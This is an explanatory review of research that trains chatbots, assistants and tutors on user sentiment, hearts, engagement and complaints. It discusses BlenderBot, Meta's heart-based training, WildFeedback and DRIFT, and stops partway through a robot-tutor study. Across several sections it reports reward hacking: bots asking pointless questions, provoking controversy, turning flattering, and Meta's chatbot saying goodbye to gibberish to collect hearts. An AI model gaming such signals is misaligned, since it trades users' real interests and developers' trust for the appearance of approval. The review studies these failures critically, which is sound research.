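# Learning reward signals from user emotion and sentiment in AI assistants and tutors

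## How a user's reaction becomes a training signal

People react to an AI assistant's or tutor's replies by thanking it, complaining, swearing, rephrasing their question, continuing the conversation or leaving. Some developers turn these reactions into numbers and adjust the system to give more of the replies that scored high. Researchers have tried this with chatbots and tutoring programs, and Meta has tried it on a public chatbot. This work uses the user's emotions, while a separate line of research gives learning machines emotion-like states of their own. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys that research and sets aside human emotion as a teaching signal, calling it a different topic with a small literature.

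A student is stuck on an algebra problem, and her tutor gives her a good hint instead of the answer. She writes "ugh, I hate this". A programmer asks an assistant to tidy up a project folder, and he writes the same message when it deletes a file he needed. A sentiment classifier, a program that labels the tone of a text as positive, neutral or negative, gives both messages the same low score because the words are the same. But the tutor should keep giving hints like that one, while the assistant should stop deleting files.

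### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model builds its reply piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability. Together, these probabilities determine how likely every possible reply is in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, researchers call a rule that assigns such probabilities a policy. A reward is a single number for how desirable a reply is. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the probabilities depend on, to try to make the average reward as large as possible.

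Unlike a chess game, a hint has no rules that determine its reward, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the reward a reply would earn. Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each pair contains two replies to the same request, one that a person chose and one that they rejected. The reward model learns to give the chosen reply the higher score. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring reply. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%.

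Reward models make mistakes, and a policy that maximizes their scores can end up exploiting the mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from the model that training started with. The quantity to maximize becomes:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here, it is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability across all possible replies, with each reply weighted by its new probability. The developer picks β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase reward.

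Suppose a tutor starts out giving a hint half the time and the full answer half the time, and the answer earns a reward of 1 and the hint 0. Without a penalty, training pushes the share of answers toward 100%. With the penalty weight β at 0.5, the best trade-off is about 88% answers, and with β at 2 it is about 62%. If the reward is wrong, the penalty limits the damage but cannot reverse the direction of the change, because nothing in the formula indicates that the hint was better.

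### From a message to changed weights

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) represents one interaction as (x, y, o), where x is the conversation so far, including the latest request, y is the model's reply, and o is the user's next message. For the student, x contains the problem and her attempts, y is the hint, and o is "ugh, I hate this". For the programmer, x contains the request to tidy up, y is the reply that deleted the file, and o is again "ugh, I hate this". One conversation yields several overlapping triples, and the team obtained about 50,000 triples from 14,000 conversations.

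The next step is to turn o into a label. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, did this by applying simple rules to 3.1 million messages that people had sent to the chatbot BlenderBot. Under one rule, a reply from the bot got a 1 if the user wrote anything back and a 0 otherwise. Under another, it got a 1 if the user's next message had at least k words, with k set at 5 or 20. Further rules required at least five words and a tone that was positive, non-negative, or labeled as joy by an emotion classifier. Because "Ugh, I hate this" has only four words, the bot's reply before it gets a 1 under the first rule and a 0 under all the others, whether the user is the student or the programmer.

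Language models can do the labeling too. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) used one to grade the messages that Google's programmers sent to a coding assistant on a five-point scale, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and converted the grades into scores from −1 to 1. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model that receives both the assistant's action and the message that followed, so it could treat a deleted file differently from a hint. The judge votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward.

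A label applies only to the reply a user saw, but training needs scores for replies that nobody has reacted to yet. A reward model can predict those scores. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained one in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart that people can attach to a reply in the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained the model to predict the probability of a heart from the reply, the latest prompt and up to ten earlier turns. They used that probability as the reward.

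Follow-up messages can also supply preference pairs. Sometimes a user ignores a reply and rephrases the request. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) propose treating the second reply as chosen and the first as rejected. They assume the second reply was better, which will usually but not always be true.

The last step is to update the model's weights. In Meta's experiment, the policy generated four candidate replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring one more probable. A KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point, and parallel tasks rewarded helpfulness and safety. Pang and colleagues did not update their chatbot's weights. Instead, it drafted 20 replies at a time and sent the one with the highest predicted label.

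Kleine Buening and colleagues go from o to the weights without a label or a reward model. They compute the probability of each piece of the reply y twice, once given x alone and once given x and o together, and use the difference of the logarithms as the signal:

log π(piece | x, o, reply so far) − log π(piece | x, reply so far)

Training makes a piece more probable where this number is positive and less probable where it is negative. In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence and complains. Training then makes the extra words less probable. The method needs no label, but someone or something must still interpret the message. How the student's complaint affects the hint depends on what the model would have written if it had already seen the complaint.

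### Feeling, tone, satisfaction and engagement

Research on emotion in text often uses its terms inconsistently. *Are they different?*, by Pajunen, Munezero and colleagues, attributes much of this inconsistency to a failure to distinguish affect, feeling, emotion, sentiment and opinion. The distinctions matter for training because a developer might measure one of these in place of another.

Affect is the emotional state a person feels, and its valence is how pleasant or unpleasant that state is. Expression is what shows in a person's face, voice or choice of words. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, showed that the two can differ by using a web form designed to frustrate people. It rejected their entries and then gave them nearly impossible CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles used to block bots. Participants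 smiled in 90% of cases, although they reported significant frustration afterward. When the researchers asked other people to act out a frustrating memory, 90% did not smile.

Sentiment is the positive, neutral or negative tone of a text, which need not match the writer's feelings. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, gives the example of someone who mentions that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader doing her job. Conversely, "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off" conveys frustration without an overtly negative word. Nam and colleagues found a similar mismatch when programmers pasted error messages into the chat. The classifier often marked these messages as negative although the programmer had expressed no feeling, so the team had to separate the human-written text from the log and score it again.

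Frustration is an unpleasant feeling that comes from a blocked goal, while satisfaction is a judgment about whether the reply met the user's needs. A student can be frustrated with algebra and satisfied with a tutor's hint. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) defines dissatisfaction as a reaction to a reply that the user perceives as failing to meet their intent, preferences or needs. One of its cases shows how little tone dissatisfaction may carry. A user who had asked ChatGPT for an Instagram profile text for a shop selling Apple Watches marked the result as dissatisfying and replied only "SHORTER". Some datasets now separate emotion from satisfaction, such as *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026), which gives every user message a label for each.

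Engagement is how much a person takes part, measured by replies, words, time or return visits. It can rise because the interaction is going badly. In the Google data, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their length rule has the same weakness, since a long message may be a tirade against the bot.

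### Implicit feedback and context-free signals

Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a rating or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a judgment that someone infers from what the user says or does next. Papers use these terms differently. Han and colleagues call a heart reaction implicit, although users add it to express a judgment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a "thank you" in the chat as an explicit cue, although nobody asked for feedback and an algorithm has to find it.

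A message can also convey more than approval or disapproval. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) separates the polarity of feedback from its content. A user who asks "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" implies that the first plot fell short and also says how to fix it. A sentiment score keeps at most the polarity and loses the requested fix.

A context-free signal is a score f(o) computed from the user's reaction o alone. Two interactions with the same reaction must get the same score, even if the request, the reply, the history, the user's goal or the eventual outcome differs. Examples include the sentiment of the user's next message, its length, and whether there is a next message at all. The votes in *OpenClaw-RL* are not context-free, because the judge also receives the action.

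A reward model does not correct a label that was assigned without context, even though it takes x and y as input. If the labels come from a sentiment classifier, the reward model can learn quite accurately that students stuck on algebra dislike hints, and it will then give hints a low reward. The context helps the model predict the reaction but not interpret it.

More context does not always make dissatisfaction easier to detect. Saito and colleagues compared several inputs for detecting dissatisfied messages, using a measure of accuracy on which random guessing scores 17.8%. GPT-5.1, given no examples, scored 25.9% from the user's message alone but 19.9% when it also had the assistant's preceding reply, partly because it mistook ordinary changes of topic for dissatisfaction. In contrast, one method that looks for unusual messages improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when the researchers added the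 user's previous message.

### Why developers want these signals

Preference pairs usually come from paid annotators. Users also react without being asked, and Pang and colleagues argue for using these reactions because they come from the people the system will continue to serve and add no annotation cost. Liu and colleagues point out that asking users for feedback directly can interrupt them, and most don't answer. Among 372 programmers at Google, about 0.6% of turns received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while about 8% contained positive or negative sentiment.

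Other conversations contain more feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found it in 77 of 223 conversations from a large public collection. Liu and colleagues labeled every turn in a smaller sample and found feedback in more than half of the user messages late in a conversation. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that developers typically discard this material.

Such signals are attractive because they are plentiful and inexpensive, but this does not show that training on them produces better replies. That conclusion depends on six separate premises, and one can hold while another fails. For example, a classifier may correctly detect a student's annoyance when the algebra caused it, not the tutor's reply.

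1. The reaction can be read correctly. A low score means that the user really was displeased, and a high score that the user really was pleased.
2. Those who react stand for those who do not. The people who write "ugh" or "thanks" want the same things from the system as the many who move on in silence.
3. The reply caused the feeling. The user is reacting to y, and not to the task, the deadline or an earlier mistake.
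4. What feels good now serves the user's aim. A reply that pleases the student tonight also helps her to pass the exam.
5. The user knows enough to judge. Someone who is happy with an answer would still be happy after learning whether it was correct.
6. All this still holds once training rewards the model for producing the reaction. The link between pleased users and good replies survives when the policy is looking for whatever pleases.

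## Sentiment, reactions and engagement as rewards for chatbots and assistants

Researchers were training chatbots on their users' moods several years before ChatGPT. The bots in experiments from 2019 to 2023 were small and clumsy by today's standards, so their scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The experiments are still useful for comparing how different rewards affect behavior, because researchers trained otherwise similar bots on different user reactions, such as laughter, votes or long replies.

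### Mood, laughter and length as rewards (2019–2020)

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT put more than 40 chatbots on a public website for *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). The bots had been trained on film dialogue and Reddit threads. Over several months, the team collected 14,232 exchanges, each consisting of a user's message and a bot's response. It computed rewards from the text afterwards, so it could test many rewards on the same conversations.

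To measure sentiment, the team used DeepMoji, a program that predicts which of 64 emojis fits a piece of text. They gave happier emojis higher weights and rewarded each bot message with the weighted sum of the predictions for the user's response. A related reward favored conversations whose happiest moment came after their unhappiest one. The laughter reward counted how many times "ha" appeared in the user's response, and another reward counted the words the user typed.

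The reward for conversation length was γ^(N−n) × N for message n in a conversation of N messages, where γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.5, the last message of a ten-message conversation gets 10, the one before it 5 and the one before that 2.5. The message after which the user left therefore gets the largest reward, whereas it would get 0 under the simplest rule that Pang and colleagues later used for BlenderBot.

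Two more rewards depended on what the bot wrote. One measured how close its message was in meaning to the user's, and the other gave half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark.

To learn from these rewards, the team used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each possible choice. Here a choice is the next word, out of a vocabulary of 20,000. If s is the conversation so far and a is the next word, the estimate Q(s, a) should satisfy:

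Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

In this formula, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the conversation after that word, and a′ ranges over the words that could come next. The factor γ, again 0.5, makes later rewards count for less. At the end of the bot's message, s′ also includes the user's response, which is how the user's reaction affects the estimates for the words before it.

The training was offline, meaning that the bot learned from a fixed record and could not try anything out. This causes a problem. Estimates for word sequences that rarely occur in the record are unreliable, and taking the maximum selects the ones that happen to be too high. A bot that learns while chatting would use the overrated words, get a poor response and correct its estimate. Offline, nothing corrects it. The team's first remedy was to compute each estimate of future reward five times, with random parts of the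 network switched off, and keep the lowest. The second and more important one was a KL penalty. The quantity to maximize was:

average reward / c − KL(policy ‖ starting model)

This is the formula from the previous section divided by β, with β then replaced by c, which the team set to 2. For each word, the bot receives r/c + log p − log π, where p is the word's probability under the starting model and π is its probability under the current policy. Words that the starting model would hardly ever use have a very negative log p, so the bot benefits from using them only if they bring a large reward.

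Without the penalty, the bot earned the easiest reward by asking a question in every message. It also filled each message to the limit of 30 tokens (words or punctuation marks), producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The question reward required no reaction from the user, so the bot could earn it even when the question made no sense. With the penalty, the bots kept to plausible language and became polite, supportive and cheerful. They also got better ratings, with the best version scoring 14.67 in total, compared with 11.91 for the plain version.

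These totals come from 90 paid raters, who talked to the bots and gave 718 ratings. They rated each bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so a total can range from 5 to 35. To compare rewards, the team also trained eight bots with the penalty, each on a single reward. The bot trained on user sentiment scored highest, at 15.40. The bot trained on upvotes and downvotes, which users could give by clicking arrows next to a message, scored 13.00. The bots trained on words typed, conversation length and laughter scored 13.70, 13.57 and 12.98, respectively.

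Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals are a more scalable way to learn preferences than votes, but their evidence is fairly weak. The bot trained on sentiment scored 15.40 ± 1.49 and the bot trained on votes scored 13.00 ± 1.65, so the 95% confidence intervals overlap. If the ratings are independent, the gap is about twice its standard error, which is not much when the winner is the best of eight bots. The bot rewarded for asking questions came second, with 14.71, although its reward didn't measure users' feelings. Users had also seldom voted, so the vote-trained bot had little to learn from. The comparison shows at most that sentiment is more plentiful than votes, and doesn't establish which is the better guide to what a user thinks.

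A bigger problem, reported in a footnote to the paper, is that the trained bots got more positive reactions from users than the starting model, which had received no reward training, but no better quality ratings. The follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), gives the numbers, with the starting model scoring 18.59, about three points more than the sentiment-trained bot.

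For this second paper, the team collected 46,061 exchanges and removed about 900 that contained profanity, single characters or other unusable input. They did this to keep the bots from learning bad language, but it also removed some of the users' clearest expressions of displeasure. The team then checked 30 candidate rewards against the votes and kept those that were higher for upvoted messages. Conversation length was not higher for these messages, so it was excluded. When 80 new raters tried bots built on a different starting model, sentiment lost its advantage, with the sentiment-trained bot scoring 14.40 and the vote-trained bot 14.53. A bot rewarded only for not repeating itself scored 15.48, and the starting model again scored highest, at 16.03.

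The reward training did achieve its aim. One bot trained on a mixture of rewards drew more positive reactions than any other bot in its comparison, including the starting model, but its rating total was only 11.30. The largest gap was in diversity, because the trained bots repeated themselves. The team suspects that, with so little data, the bots had settled on a few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

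One of the paper's sample conversations suggests another reason. A bot wishes the user a great day, the user thanks it for being sweet, and the bot answers, "so, i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people." The thank-you earns a high sentiment score, but it is also just a polite reply to good wishes. A bot can learn to draw out such replies without improving the conversation, which is a problem for the fourth premise, that what feels good serves the user's aim.

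### Rewarding whatever the user writes next (2021–2023)

The MIT bots learned from a few hundred exchanges each, on average. Pang and colleagues had 3.1 million user messages from BlenderBot conversations, and their comparison shows more clearly how the choice of signal changes a bot's behavior. For each signal, they used a separate classifier to choose the bot's reply from 20 drafts.

The classifiers were right only 60% to 76% of the time on test sets where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also tried to predict how many more messages a user would write in the conversation, but abandoned the attempt because accuracy stayed below 60%. How long someone keeps chatting apparently depends on much more than one reply.

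Five crowdworkers compared each new reply with the ordinary bot's reply. GPT-3.5 then labeled the replies for unwanted behavior, a simpler task on which it agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time. The first column of numbers below is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| What the bot tried to get | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
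|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| A positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| A joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Provoking people is one way to get a reply, and the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5% when the bot tried to get any reply. It fell to 8.5% when the bot chose replies that were likely to bring joy. With 200 replies per bot, the increase amounts to 15 messages and could partly be chance, but the halving is harder to attribute to chance. All of the signals made the bot seek more information from users, which is an easy way to get an answer.

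Crowdworkers also preferred the joy rule's replies. They chose them in 36.5% of comparisons, chose the ordinary bot's in 27%, and called the rest a tie. The rule based on long replies did slightly better, although it made the bot more unfriendly.

In this experiment, positive emotion was a safer target than engagement. But Pang and colleagues worry about which subjects a bot optimized for joy will avoid. A user who wants to talk about an injustice or a bad day is unlikely to respond with joy, however good the reply is. A bot that produces half as many controversial messages may be avoiding such subjects, which the researchers did not test.

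Selecting from 20 drafts also limited how bad the replies could get, since BlenderBot might have written any of them anyway. The researchers note that reinforcement learning would need extra precautions to keep the model from gaming their imperfect classifiers.

Chai Research, which runs a popular chatbot app, explicitly aimed to increase engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on signals such as whether users asked the bot to try again, and used it to reject low-scoring draft replies. In live tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and over 30% more users came back. Such a reward can therefore increase engagement at commercial scale. But conversation length was both the goal and the main measure of success, so the tests don't show whether the conversations were any good.

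*NARLE* (2021), by Zhou, Deshmukh and colleagues, used emotion for the narrower purpose of training an email assistant to work out what the writer wants. It treated the emotion in the user's response as a reward for getting this right, and the training improved accuracy on two such tasks. In this setting a wrong action is a likely cause of annoyance, whereas annoyance in an open-ended chat has many other possible causes.

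### Hearts in the Meta AI chatbot (2025)

Han and colleagues applied the approach to a large language model with real users. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the MIT bots had. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback, can use any binary signal about a reply. The options they list include thumbs up and down, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. They chose the heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction.

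The team wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. Hearts are rare, but at Meta's scale they still provide a lot of data. To test the link with satisfaction, the team checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first visit. Users who had given hearts were more likely to be, even after adjusting for first-day usage. The correlation was weaker for thumbs up and negative for thumbs down.

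This does not show that getting users to give more hearts would make more of them return, because people who already enjoy the chatbot may both give hearts and come back. The team describes hearts as a practical proxy and says it does not claim to optimize users' true satisfaction.

People gave hearts mostly in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. They also tended to give them at the end of a conversation, to close it warmly. The training data for the reward model, a smaller Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, reflected both habits.

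The reward model worked well by the usual measures. It ranked a reply that had received a heart above one that had not 85% of the time. It could also predict, before release, how a new chatbot version would affect the number of hearts. The team had ten past versions, none trained for hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests.

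A separate experiment tested how much the lack of comparisons matters. A user gives a heart to a single reply, without a rejected reply to compare it with, and may be reacting to the request or to something earlier in the conversation. The team took a public set of preference pairs and discarded one reply from each, leaving only accepted or rejected replies to different requests. A reward model trained on these was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained the usual way. This shows that the missing reply matters little. It doesn't show that a heart is as good a judgment as a comparison, because the labels in the public set came from people who had compared two replies, while hearts come from people who saw only one.

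The model gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. It was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data helped little, so the team decided to rely on other rewards to keep the chatbot safe.

The helpfulness reward model had learned from annotators' preference pairs, and the safety reward model penalized harmful replies. Each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three resulting chatbots, and each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

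| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the moderate weight and by 28% at the high one. The statistical evidence for the larger increase is strong, but the 95% confidence interval for the smaller one runs from under 1% to about 19%. In absolute numbers, the high weight brought only 280 more hearts per million prompts, so nearly all users behaved as before, and the test cannot show whether they liked the change.

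The helpfulness reward model scored the new chatbots lower. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop from 1.53 to 1.28 means an annotator would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time. The share of unsafe replies to adversarial prompts rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% at both weights. Han and colleagues consider some loss of this kind unavoidable because the same amount of training has to serve more goals.

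The replies changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The risks of an agreeable tone were already well known, because OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update for excessive flattery a few weeks before Meta's paper came out.

At the high weight, the chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people give hearts when they leave. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was satisfied. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the chatbot wished them well and said "Bye!" each time. Meta's researchers call this reward hacking. They report it only for the high weight, but the chatbot trained with the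 moderate weight already used "bye" almost three times as often as the original.

Both trained chatbots also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, a less obvious change that may matter more. In one example, a user says that their day is going badly. Both the original reply and the one with the higher predicted chance of a heart offer to listen and ask whether the user would like to talk. The original ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The other reply leaves out that question, says that tough times are temporary, and lists places to get help. That may suit someone in crisis, but most people having a bad day probably need the question more than the list.

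When Pang and colleagues rewarded BlenderBot for getting any reply, it asked more questions and provoked people to keep them talking. Meta rewarded its chatbot for hearts, and it instead ended conversations early. Both models learned when in a conversation the signal usually appears. Meta used a KL penalty, but this did not prevent the early endings because "bye" is an ordinary word.

The team's solution was to try several weights and keep the moderate one. The team also suggests rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye would count only when the user is really leaving. This would restore some of the context that a heart lacks, but it hasn't been tested. The paper also doesn't report whether more people came back to the two trained chatbots than to the original, even though the team chose hearts partly because of their link with returning users.

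### Turning complaints into preference pairs

Developers can learn what to do more of from heart reactions and expressions of joy, but in conversations with general assistants, complaints are more common than praise. For *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched 148,715 ChatGPT conversations and found 27,711 messages expressing dissatisfaction and 8,186 expressing satisfaction.

GPT-4 labeled satisfaction and dissatisfaction, using nine categories for each. The categories for dissatisfaction include negative feedback, pointing out a factual error, asking for a revision and having unrealistic expectations. Those for satisfaction include gratitude, praise, joking with the assistant and sharing personal details. The researchers compared the labels with those of human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa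 was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction, roughly how well the experts agreed with one another.

The categories are much broader than emotion. Someone who asks for a second draft may be happy with the first, and a user with unrealistic expectations may have received the best possible answer. But the instructions ask GPT-4 to judge dissatisfaction specifically with the assistant's previous reply. If it follows them, it could in principle recognize that a student who writes "ugh, I hate this" is annoyed by the algebra rather than the hint.

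A complaint identifies a bad reply, but a preference pair also needs a better one. Shi and colleagues construct it as follows:

1. They take the conversation up to the reply that caused the complaint and use it as the prompt.
2. They mark that reply as rejected.
3. GPT-4 reads the complaint and summarizes what the user wants, for example short and direct answers.
4. GPT-4 writes a new reply with this summary as an instruction, plus a request to keep the reply safe. This becomes the chosen reply.

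In a second version, the model being trained writes both replies, one with the summary and one without. Smaller models often fail to follow the summary, so the researchers discard pairs in which the chosen reply does not fit the summary better than the other reply does. The method yielded 20,281 examples. The user never sees the new reply, so the "chosen" label depends on GPT-4's interpretation of what the user wanted.

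After training on the pairs with GPT-4's replies, the small model Phi 3 improved on several benchmarks. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. On the harder technical questions of Arena-Hard, it rose from 15.4% to 32.4%.

Most of this improvement seems to come from learning from GPT-4's writing, with users' complaints adding about two points. The researchers also trained Phi 3 on a comparison set, UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 wrote two replies to each prompt and picked the better one without any user feedback. This version scored 32.5% and 30.5%. For another model, Qwen 2, the feedback-based version did slightly worse than the comparison version on AlpacaEval when GPT-4 wrote the replies, but clearly better when Qwen 2 wrote its own (42.6% against 38.3%).

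The second result is better evidence that complaints are useful, because no stronger model wrote the answers, although GPT-4 still summarized the complaints and filtered the pairs. The researchers also note that users may ask for harmful things, and that a dataset built from feedback overrepresents dissatisfied users.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model in training write the chosen replies, instead of a stronger writer. It starts with the WildFeedback labels, in which about 12% of conversations contain dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction, and again uses the reply that drew the complaint as the rejected one. To get the chosen reply, it shows the model the whole conversation, including the complaint, asks for an improved reply, and uses whatever the model writes. It then trains the model on these pairs, has the improved model write new chosen replies, and repeats the process.

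The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair it makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π is a reply's probability under the current policy and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The function σ turns a gap into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the policy acts as its own reward model. *DRIFT* sets β to 0.1. Before training, both logarithms are 0, so σ is 50%. If training makes the chosen reply ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, σ rises to about 61%.

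DPO learns little when the two replies are nearly the same, because the push toward one cancels the push away from the other. This happens when a model produces both replies itself. Wang and colleagues say that using an actual reply that a user disliked as the rejected one prevents this. Their proof that training improves the model assumes that the chosen reply is really better than the rejected one often enough, but nobody checks this for individual pairs. If the labeling step mistakes a student's "ugh" at a hint for criticism of the tutor, the hint becomes the rejected reply. The model then writes something meant to please her more, perhaps the full answer, and that becomes the chosen reply.

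Before the first round, the researchers gave the model a short warm-up on 491 pairs of replies in which a user had complained about one reply and then expressed satisfaction with the revised one. The results below are for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5. WildBench is a set of difficult requests from real users, and AI judges gave all three scores.

| Model | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
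|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| 7B, after the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| 7B, after two rounds | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |
| 14B, before training | 55.1 | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| 14B, after the 491 pairs | 54.9 | 40.3% | 45.8% |
| 14B, after two rounds | 58.3 | 45.3% | 44.9% |

These gains took the larger model past GPT-4o-mini, which scored 57.1 on WildBench. But part of the improvement in win rate comes from longer answers, which AI judges tend to prefer. The 14B model's replies on WildBench grew by 22%. When length is taken into account, the 491 pairs alone produced most of the smaller model's gain, and the larger model finished slightly below its score after the warm-up. The roughly 11,000 complaints helped mainly on WildBench. *DRIFT* appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference.

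Comparisons with other methods help show which part of the recipe matters. When the researchers kept the complaint-based approach to the chosen reply but let the model write the rejected one as well, the 7B model's WildBench score fell to 46.2. When they used replies that had satisfied users as the chosen ones, it fell to 37.9. The researchers attribute this drop to the fixed set of satisfying replies, which becomes outdated as the model improves. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT wrote these replies for earlier users, and Qwen2.5 may already have been better than some of them.

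Hiding the complaint from the model while it wrote the chosen reply lowered the score only slightly, from 51.7 to 51.0. So the model hardly used what the users had said about the problem, the information that methods based on the content of follow-up messages try to recover.

The complaints may not have been necessary for the larger model. The researchers ran the same procedure on UltraFeedback, where the rejected replies had low scores from GPT-4 rather than complaints from users. The 14B model scored 59.3 on WildBench, one point more than with real complaints, and the 7B model scored 50.3, about a point less. Pairing a model's own fresh replies with weaker ones from elsewhere seems to help whether a dissatisfied user or GPT-4 identified the weaker ones.

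## Learners' emotions as rewards for tutors

Many people chat with a bot for company or fun, so a pleased reaction is part of what they came for. A student wants to learn something, and she may be unhappy while doing so. Because a test can show whether she succeeded, experiments with tutors can check the fourth premise, that what feels good now serves the user's aim, against something other than the user's reaction.

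### Responding to emotion, rewarding it and measuring it

Most tutoring programs that track students' feelings use them only to choose a response. If a student seems frustrated, the program might offer an easier problem, just as it might after a wrong answer. In the Wayang geometry tutor, an on-screen character mirrors the student's estimated mood, so it may look bored when the student seems bored, then suggest a new topic. In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016) point out that developers typically write the rules for these responses in advance and that the rules stay fixed during use. The program therefore never learns whether a rule helped.

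When emotion is the reward, the tutor learns to do whatever improves the student's mood, which could include giving her the full answer. A system can read the student's face to decide what to do, then read it again to judge how well that worked.

Researchers can also measure emotion as an outcome without letting the tutor learn from it. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) compares three AI tutors. One answered on request, another withheld help with structuring the task, and an adaptive one gave more or less help depending on what the learner did. Learners were more frustrated with the adaptive tutor than with the one that answered on request, and less frustrated than with the one that withheld help, as the researchers had predicted. When asked which tutor was most frustrating, 40 learners named the adaptive tutor, 40 the withholding one, and 18 the one that answered on request.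 If low frustration had been the reward, training would have favored the tutor that answered on request.

### A robot rewarded for happy, attentive faces

Gordon and colleagues used emotion as a reward. Over two months, 34 children aged 3 to 5 in three preschool classrooms near Boston played a Spanish vocabulary game on a tablet. Their teammate was Tega, a furry robot the size of a teddy bear. A cartoon toucan on the tablet taught the words. Tega's hints followed a script, and it learned only how to react emotionally.

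A phone beside the robot ran Affdex, commercial software that estimates emotions from facial expressions. It scored the child's valence from −100 to 100 and engagement from 0 to 100. The engagement score was based on the child's face, not on how long the child played.

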